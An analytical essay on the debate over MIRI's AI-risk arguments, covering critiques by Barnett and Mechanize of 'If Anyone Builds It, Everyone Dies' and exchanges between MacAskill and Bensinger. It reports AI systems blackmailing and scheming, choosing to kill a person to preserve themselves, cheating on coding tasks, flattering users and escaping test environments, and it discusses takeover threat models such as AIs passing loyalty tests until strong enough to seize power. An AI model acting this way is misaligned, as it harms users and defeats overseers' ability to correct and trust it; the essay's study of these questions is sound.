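### How much GPT-4 proves

Whether Barnett's evidence damages MIRI's case depends partly on the role complexity played in that case. Even if human values took only a hundred bits to describe, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, or about 10³⁰, so nobody would hit the right one by luck. Another commenter concluded that an AI built without skilled steering would be unlikely to share our values even if those values were much simpler.

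If MIRI's argument is only that luck won't be enough, GPT-4 doesn't affect it. Complexity adds to that argument only if it also makes values harder to aim at deliberately. Yudkowsky said in his 2023 reply that complexity makes the work harder and more dangerous, which suggests that he believed it does. Barnett's evidence counts against that belief to the extent that developers can aim an AI at a model's answers.

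Aiming at those answers could still lead to disaster. Suppose a model judges all but one in a million outcomes as a sensible person would. A test on a thousand everyday outcomes would have a 99.9 per cent chance of finding no mistakes. But a powerful AI that searches a billion outcomes for the highest score will find about a thousand that the model has misjudged. If the model has wildly overrated even one of these, the AI may choose it, just as the Pump produced the explosion. So a model that judges outcomes as well as an ordinary person may be good enough for conversation but still unsafe for a powerful AI to optimize for.

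Even if Barnett is entirely right about specification, MIRI need not become much more hopeful. Suppose success requires a good specification (probability 0.5) and an AI that cares about it (probability 0.02), and the two are independent. The chance of success is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. If GPT-4 raises the first probability to 1, the chance of success rises only to 0.02. By contrast, someone who started with 0.5 for each would go from 0.25 to 0.5. Soares has said that most of the problem is aiming a powerful mind at anything at all, and someone who believes that can accept all of Barnett's evidence and remain about as worried.

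By July 2026, AI models that handled everyday requests well had also escaped their test environments, as Soares's complaint about the "Pacing the Frontier" letter assumed. Accidents like these help show who was right about getting AI to follow people's intentions, but they don't show whether either side was fair, which depends on how accurately it reported what the other had written.

### Whether the popular critics attack a straw man

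Critics who say that Yudkowsky expected AIs not to understand people are attacking a straw man. The best evidence is the essay itself, in which the Pump can't misunderstand its user because it doesn't understand anything, and Yudkowsky's remedy is a genie with the right values rather than a better-informed one. Bensinger's essay and the technical agenda also support the straw man charge, because both explain that an AI could know what people want without wanting it too.

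The evidence on timing favors the critic. Yudkowsky's 2010 remark and Bensinger's admission suggest that MIRI expected good language ability to come much later than it did. A critic can fairly say so, but can't cite the essay as evidence for it, and still has to explain why getting that ability early makes alignment easier.

cubefox is not guilty either, having argued from what models do and not just from what they understand. Yudkowsky's reply mostly dealt with understanding, so it didn't quite meet the objection. Still, good behaviour from a chatbot can't refute the essay. Yudkowsky's argument is about a device powerful enough to reach futures that its user never thought of, and a model that writes a poem on request is not doing that. It may be evidence about the larger argument.

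### Whether Barnett does

Barnett attributes to MIRI the view that specifying human values would be hard. Soares's talk and the Arbital pages show that people at MIRI held this view, so Johnson and Blair's second condition is not met, and the main charge against Barnett therefore fails. Barnett also states several times what he is not claiming.

The best evidence for the charge is the Arbital page that calls for a function of the whole physical universe. A commenter who had read the posts Barnett cites found no sign in them that MIRI thought it would be hard to build an AI with GPT-4's understanding and willingness to answer honestly. Barnett himself supplied the standard of an ordinary person's judgment, but he acknowledges this and argues for the standard, so his readers can see what they would have to accept. If the standard is too low, he has made a bad inference from MIRI's texts rather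 than misreported them.

Barnett's argument is weaker when he calls the essay's portrayal misleading. Yudkowsky attacks the idea of writing wishes out by hand, and Barnett agrees that this fails. Barnett himself says the complexity of value shows that an AI has to learn values, but not how hard it is to learn them. His complaint should be directed at people who later used the essay to argue that alignment is hard.

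A year after his post, Barnett wrote that its language had been careless and restated his main idea. He now said that many people on LessWrong around 2015 had expected an AI to follow a flawed goal with disastrous literalness, whereas language models usually do what their users mean. He acknowledged that this was not identical to his original claim. The new version is easier to understand but harder to check, because it is about what a large group commonly believed, which nobody can look up the way they can look up Soares's talk.

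### Whether MIRI retreated to a motte

A critic who makes this charge would say that MIRI's bailey was "human values are so complex that specifying them will be very hard" and its motte is "human values are complex". The Arbital page about niceness supports the charge because it explicitly states the stronger claim. Yudkowsky's remark that nothing he had argued in the essay ruled out people entering the 13,333 bits by hand also supports it. Someone who had read both could easily think that he had made the claim safer once language models appeared.

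But Yudkowsky was talking about the essay, not alignment. He still says that alignment is very hard, because nobody knows how to make an AI prefer any particular thing. Bensinger's essay and the technical agenda show that MIRI was distinguishing an AI's knowledge from its preferences long before critics cited GPT-4 against it. Like Ruth's paper on her gauges, "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" is one step in a longer argument.

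The charge also requires that MIRI later returned to the bold claim without a new argument. Neither Yudkowsky's comments nor the other replies to Barnett show this. They answer his question about specifying with an assertion about caring, but don't then return to the claim that specifying is hard.

The better complaint is that they avoided a question about their own past views. Bensinger came closest to answering it when he admitted that language ability had arrived earlier than he expected. Yudkowsky could have settled his part by saying whether he expected in 2017 that a machine would rank outcomes as well as an ordinary person, and tell people its ranking, before it became dangerously powerful.

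## Reviews of a popular book whose longer case is online

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) for people who had never followed the debate about AI risk. The book relies much less on the complexity of human values than Yudkowsky's 2007 essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" did. Rob Bensinger quotes Yudkowsky's explanation in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky thinks current methods are so poor that an AI built with them is unlikely to come close to human values, so there is little point in worrying about the few it would miss. Refuting the 2007 essay therefore does little to weaken the book's argument.

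### What is in the book and what is online

The book's title, abbreviated IABIED, leaves out two conditions. In the sentence that *IABIED Book Review* quotes as the thesis, Yudkowsky and Soares write that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. They don't claim that nobody could ever build one safely.

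*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, by S.K., a defender of the book, outlines it chapter by chapter. The first six chapters contain the main argument. Humanity's power comes from its intelligence, and nobody understands the inside of an AI well enough to know why it does one thing rather than another. Training gives an AI goals that at best correlate with what its makers wanted, and a superintelligence with such goals would fight humanity and win. Chapters 7 to 9 tell a story about a fictional AI called Sable. In chapters 10 and 11, the authors argue that alignment is far from solved. They then call for an international agreement to stop anyone from building a superintelligence until alignment is solved.

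The book links to an online supplement, where Yudkowsky and Soares answer objections, list cases of AI systems misbehaving and say more about AI companies' alignment plans. Bensinger explains that they wrote little in the book about some topics, such as AIs speeding up AI research, because these are uncertain and don't affect the main issue. His explanation implies that the core of the argument is in the book. Bensinger did not write the book and was giving his own views, but a critic can reasonably start from them.

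The book's tone was deliberate too. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander reports that MIRI thinks the public is sick of cautious messages and might respond to a clear, unambivalent case. Authors who choose to write this way should expect critics to hold them to what they wrote.

### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work in the economy. They wrote their essay because critics had told them that their work would destroy the world. Because there was no standard text to answer, they responded to the newest book by Yudkowsky, whom they consider the critics' central figure.

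Barnett and colleagues attribute two claims to the book:

1. AIs trained by methods like today's will be fundamentally alien, with preferences very different from people's.
2. Once they are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

This summary is fair because it keeps the condition about training methods, which the title omits. It is supported by a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares call a mature AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". S.K., who is on the other side, describes the argument in much the same way.

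Their main complaint is about evidence. In the chapter on why AIs will be misaligned, they found an 800-word dialogue between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about an invented company that trains an AI called Mink, and practically no research. They think a theory of how training works should predict something about current AIs, though they don't demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. Millions of people use current AIs every day without catching them plotting to kill everyone.

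Yudkowsky and Soares reply that companies train a chatbot until it sounds friendly, so its friendliness is poor evidence of what it wants. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could doubt a coworker's friendliness in the same way when they bring homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be poisoned, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

This comparison is less helpful than it looks. Suppose one coworker in ten million is a poisoner, and poisoners bring cookies as often as kind people do. Then a coworker who brings cookies still has a one in ten million chance of being a poisoner. People eat the cookies because they already know poisoners are rare. Nobody has a record of superintelligent AIs that shows how often they are dangerous. Suppose someone starts with a probability of 0.5 that an AI's goals are dangerous, and thinks a dangerous AI would seem friendly 90 per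 cent of the time and a safe one always. If the AI seems friendly, they should lower that probability only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.5), or about 0.47. The two sides disagree about the starting probability, which Yudkowsky and Soares's theoretical arguments are supposed to settle.

Barnett and colleagues are on firmer ground when they ask what observation would count against the theory. If friendly behaviour never counts, Yudkowsky and Soares should say what would. (Bensinger puts a similar question to optimists who hope that AIs will help to solve alignment. He asks what result would convince them that this isn't working, and how early they would expect to see it.)

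Barnett and colleagues also attack the theory itself. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with natural selection. It would have been hard to predict that evolution would produce a love of ice cream, and they think it will be just as hard to predict what an AI will want once it has more power. Barnett and colleagues object that natural selection changes only the genes, which hold little of the information in a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent, the standard method of training an AI, adjusts all the AI's parameters. They think upbringing is a better comparison, because someone raised where everybody condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

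A commenter on the EA Forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay replied that developers adjust all the parameters with one simple rule, which would easily fit into DNA, so being able to change every parameter gives them little fine control. S.K. pointed out that upbringing is much less reliable when it comes to extramarital sex.

Barnett and colleagues write that the book's argument requires readers to ignore direct evidence and trust the link between evolution and gradient descent. Bensinger, answering a different critic, says Yudkowsky and Soares don't rest their main case on this analogy and discuss the differences between evolution and AI engineering on pages 64 and 65. He says they use the analogy to illustrate one point, that what training rewards and what a much smarter mind ends up wanting are connected in a complicated way. If he is right, Barnett and colleagues exaggerated the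 book's reliance on the analogy. Readers can check his account against the book.

Finally, Barnett and colleagues dispute the claim that people will get only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their ideas only before an AI is strong enough to kill everyone, and that the ideas have to work afterwards. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line. They argue that Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world, and that AIs will pass through a similar stage, in which engineers can find and fix problems, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

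In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer an objection like this with a story about captive dragons. Whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly makes little difference, because once they are grown "they will all look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would help. This addresses the example but not the point, and the generations of genetically enhanced people in their own counterexample don't exist either. Bensinger makes the same point with a general who gets one new soldier a day. The general may pass every loyalty test while his army is too small for a coup, but the tests won't reliably show what he will do when it is large enough. Barnett and colleagues could answer that a general with half an army might try something and give himself away. That reply would address the point, and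 it follows from what they say about Microsoft.

### How far their verdict goes

Barnett and colleagues took at least three points from the supplement, so nobody can fairly accuse them of ignoring it. Besides the dragons, they discuss what AIs do when users deliberately feed them strange inputs, and they reproduce a list of six cases that Yudkowsky and Soares offer as evidence that AIs have alien drives:

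- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people and schemed.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a scenario Anthropic had invented.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT began to flatter its users excessively after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this is human behaviour, and point out that Hitler was a real person. S.K. thinks they have missed how strange it was that Grok needed so little prompting. According to S.K., an employee had merely instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, and hardly any human would respond to that by playing Hitler. Barnett and colleagues quote only the first line of each case and mark the rest as cut, so their readers can't tell whether Yudkowsky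 and Soares had already made this point.

S.K. adds evidence of other odd drives, such as GPT-4o's obsession with spirals. This is useful to anyone who wants to know whether AIs are alien, but it isn't among the six cases, so Barnett and colleagues did not misread the list by not discussing it.

After disputing six pieces of evidence, Barnett and colleagues conclude that Yudkowsky and Soares "never present any meaningful empirical evidence for their worldview". Nick Laing, commenting on a copy of their essay, called this false, describing the evidence as weak but meaningful. He has a point, because Yudkowsky and Soares did present evidence, even if it fits a rival theory better. Barnett and colleagues could have defended the narrower claim that the chapter on misalignment contains almost no research, and that the cases in the supplement fit human drives at least as well as alien ones.

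"Never" also extends the verdict from the book to everything its authors have written. The essay does this again when it accuses them of failing to anticipate language models and then insisting that their theories had always fitted the new evidence. Barnett and colleagues suggest that either Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpret their old claims or the claims were too vague to conflict with anything. They quote none of the old claims. They also don't consider that some of those claims may have been clear and compatible with the evidence, a possibility that should have been familiar to Barnett after his own quarrel with MIRI. For example, Bensinger wrote in 2013 that an AI could understand its makers perfectly and not care, and chatbots that understand people do not conflict with that.

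Finally, they call the authors' method more like theology than science, because it is untestable, concerns idealised beings of enormous power and uses parables to reach a conclusion about the end of the world. This is a harsh description of the book, but they explain what they mean and give reasons. Lewiński would probably not object to it in a setting where nobody expects charity. They give much less support for applying the description to the rest of MIRI's work.

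### Whether they should have answered a better version

In a comment on the EA Forum copy of the critique, Tristan said he was rather convinced by Yudkowsky and Soares's overall argument but thought the book's version was not particularly strong. He would not have objected to a book review. But Barnett and colleagues had set out to answer their critics in general, and he thought the lack of a single standard text was a reason to consult several, as academics do.

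Another commenter, Yarrow Bouchard, asked him which version was better and how it differed from the one in the book. Yudkowsky and Soares had written the book with great care and meant it to be up to date, so a critic could reasonably expect to find their best argument there. Reviewers of living authors seldom compare several versions of the same argument, as an expert on Aristotle might.

Tristan then named Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Rob Miles's videos. As he remembered their argument, a superintelligence would be disastrous if it pursued anything short of humanity's collective preferences, which nobody can define. Its goals would only have to differ from ours, not be alien. Bouchard replied that Yudkowsky and Soares make a different argument, because they do claim that the preferences will be alien, and that replacing their claim with a more defensible one was no longer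 steelmanning.

Both of them were right about something. Tristan had found a gap in the essay. If a superintelligence with human-like goals would be dangerous, showing that AIs behave like humans is not very reassuring. S.K. makes the same point, arguing that if AIs have human drives, aligning them might be no easier than keeping the Germans from becoming Nazis would have been. Barnett and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They note that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour enhancing human intelligence, and ask why superintelligent AIs would be worse than superintelligent people if the two were morally similar. That is a good question for Yudkowsky and Soares, but it doesn't answer Tristan, who said he would fear a superintelligent human too.

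Bouchard was right that an argument by Bostrom can't show that Barnett and colleagues misrepresented Yudkowsky. It shows only that refuting one book doesn't refute everyone who worries about AI, which Bouchard accepted. Tristan's complaint is therefore valid against the essay's opening but not against its discussion of the book. The opening presents the book as the nearest thing to a standard case for AI doom and leaves readers to assume that little else needs answering. Tristan eventually said where the stronger argument was, but he named a whole book and a series of videos and admitted that he was not an expert, so Barnett and colleagues would still have had to find it themselves.

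A "canonical" text is the most widely accepted statement of a view, but it may not be the best argument for it. In *More Was Possible*, Collier finds the book more accessible and up to date than its authors' earlier writings but "significantly less coherent". If she is right, the book may be both the canonical case and a poor sample of what its authors can do.

### MacAskill's review

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, posted a short review on Twitter that more than a hundred thousand people saw. He was disappointed that Yudkowsky and Soares hadn't updated their views in light of recent AI research or answered the criticisms of their older arguments. He criticised the evolution analogy. He also thought they had skipped the crucial period in which AIs of roughly human ability could help people align slightly more capable ones, which could then help align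 even more capable ones. He called their proposed ban extremely unlikely, possibly harmful and a distraction from more concrete plans.

Most of these verdicts are about the book, and it was fair to base them on it. MacAskill went beyond the book at least once, to answer an argument Yudkowsky had made elsewhere for why gradual progress wouldn't help. He later explained that he had expected the book to simplify its arguments, but still saw it as the authors' chance to present them at their strongest.

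Bensinger's reply draws on the book, the supplement and his own post, and these don't count equally against a review of the book. From the book, he cites the pages on evolution. He also says that the story about Sable describes the sort of AI progress MacAskill expects, without a sudden leap far beyond human ability, and that chapter 11 deals with the hope that AIs will solve alignment. If so, MacAskill overlooked parts of the book, and he can't excuse this by saying that he was reviewing only the book. Bensinger also refers him to the supplement for more on the companies' plans. That helps a reader who wants to know what Yudkowsky and Soares think of those plans, but it doesn't show that the book discusses them adequately. Other arguments, such as the one about the general, are in Bensinger's own post, and a reviewer can hardly be at fault for not answering a post about his review.

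He also complains of a common straw man, that MIRI considers work on today's AIs irrelevant because a superintelligence would be so different. MIRI actually considers the work insufficient. MacAskill responded well to this correction. He accepted the new wording for the sake of argument, then asked how anyone could be confident enough that the work would be insufficient, even with help from AIs and extra time, to conclude that only a worldwide moratorium could make a difference. His objection still applied after the correction, so it had not depended on the straw man.

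In the same exchange, Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, said he thought a reviewer was entitled to respond to the claim the book emphasised. Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to emphasise that superintelligence built on current trends is overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone, and Shlegeris thought they had failed to justify this. He told Bensinger that much weaker claims, such as that the situation is reckless and that governments may need to slow things down, matter more for deciding what to do, and that MacAskill accepted many of them.

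Bensinger had argued in his reply that even MacAskill's optimistic assumptions left at least a 10 per cent chance of ruin. MacAskill answered that the book doesn't argue for 10 per cent, and that he hadn't argued against it. Bensinger was reasoning from what he took to be MacAskill's premises to a conclusion about policy. He didn't offer the 10 per cent as a defence of the book's thesis, so his argument wasn't a motte-and-bailey, though it might look like one. The policy may not depend on the thesis anyway. S.K. points out that nobody should build a superintelligence with a 20 per cent chance of committing genocide, even if the other 80 per cent were utopia. MacAskill could agree and still prefer a mixture of smaller measures to a moratorium. In that case he and Bensinger disagree about what would reduce the risk, and proving the book's title true or false would not settle that.

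### When a pointer to the supplement is an answer

When authors ask the public to support a worldwide ban and give their reasons in a book, a critic can fairly ask whether those reasons are good enough. The authors chose what to print, so if they left out a step the argument needs, the book has a gap even if they filled it online.

The authors can object when the critic's conclusion goes beyond the book. For example, a critic is right to say that the chapter on misalignment contains hardly any research, and the supplement's list of six cases confirms that the authors put their evidence elsewhere. But if the critic says that the authors have no evidence, the critic has to address that list. The link to the supplement is printed in the book, so checking it is much less work than reading twenty years of blog posts.

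A pointer to the online material also has to lead to an answer. Barnett and colleagues followed one to the passage about dragons and found another analogy, which they thought no better than the argument it was supposed to defend. They may have dismissed it too quickly, but they were entitled to judge it. Authors sometimes treat an objection as settled because they have a page about it. If the reply on that page is bad, the critic can count it as another flaw in the case.

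Authors who add an answer to the supplement after a review appears should not accuse the reviewer of having ignored it.

Some reviewers avoided the problem by saying who their verdict was for. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a reviewer calls the first two parts of the book the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience and recommends skipping the last. The book left crucial counterarguments unanswered and did not persuade the reviewer, who would still happily recommend it to lay readers. This verdict is clearly neither a refutation nor an endorsement of MIRI. Headlines are usually less careful. Kraus (2025) reviewed the same book under the title *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, which covers the whole case for doom, though "unsettled" is a weaker claim than "theology".

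### When the defender misreads the critic

MacAskill's review was also short, and he had explained his views at greater length elsewhere. Bensinger got those views wrong. Bensinger wrote that, as far as he could tell, MacAskill was "more or less calling on governments to sit back and let it happen". He added that MacAskill thought it was a bad idea for governments to monitor computing power, and trusted even the least cautious companies to be careful.

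MacAskill denied wanting governments to sit back, and said he definitely disagreed with the claim about monitoring. He thought having the option to slow AI down would be extremely valuable, and he had written elsewhere about the need to slow an intelligence explosion. He expected humanity to make a mess of the future even if alignment succeeded, and on a podcast he had put the risk from AI at between 1 and 10 per cent. Shlegeris told Bensinger that he had at first thought the description was "a ridiculous straw man" and suspected dishonesty, but now thought Bensinger was sincerely confused.

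The claims about governments met Johnson and Blair's conditions for a straw man. The hedges in the post count in Bensinger's favour because they made clear that he was guessing. But he based much of his reply on the guess, and a reader who remembered only the argument would think MacAskill opposed regulation.

MacAskill's wording gave Bensinger some excuse. MacAskill quoted a sentence from the book demanding that governments make it illegal for AI companies to charge ahead as they have been doing, then wrote that the proposal was extremely unlikely to happen and could be harmful if implemented poorly. Oliver Habryka, who thought the review poor in several ways, agreed that, taken literally, this dismisses any such law as unlikely and probably counterproductive. But he doubted that MacAskill meant it that way, and thought Bensinger had put too much weight on one paragraph. MacAskill later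 admitted that he had worded the passage badly, and had some sympathy with the complaint that the review didn't convey how alarming he found the situation.

However, Bensinger could have seen from the short review alone that his reading was wrong. In it, MacAskill had called the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important" and suggested that governments could ban certain sorts of AI. Neither remark fits someone who wants governments to do nothing. Bensinger explained that he had taken "enormously important" as a polite phrase, partly because he still associated MacAskill with the less worried views MacAskill used to hold. Skinner accused Locke's interpreters of much the same mistake.

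The missing material elsewhere matters in the same way as it did for Barnett and colleagues. Bensinger could have criticised the review for giving a hundred thousand people the wrong impression, and he still thought it had. Since he wanted to say what MacAskill believed about governments, he had to look further than a tweet or ask him. Shlegeris also suggested a cheaper check. He had given the review and Bensinger's summary to some AI models, which judged the summary inaccurate and unfair on the basis of the review alone. A model's opinion isn't decisive, and it can depend on how somebody puts the question, but it would have warned Bensinger to reread the passage. (MacAskill had done something similar. To keep his own bias out of his summary of the book, he had GPT-5 Pro write it from a PDF. The result described superhuman AI as predictably fatal and left out the condition about current techniques.)

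Bensinger thought it odd that so few people minded how MacAskill had misdescribed MIRI, though he agreed that this didn't excuse his own mistake. He thought he should have asked MacAskill which of several positions he held and said what was wrong with each, instead of picking the most likely one and attacking it. He apologised in case he had misunderstood, and promised to link to MacAskill's answer at the top of his post.
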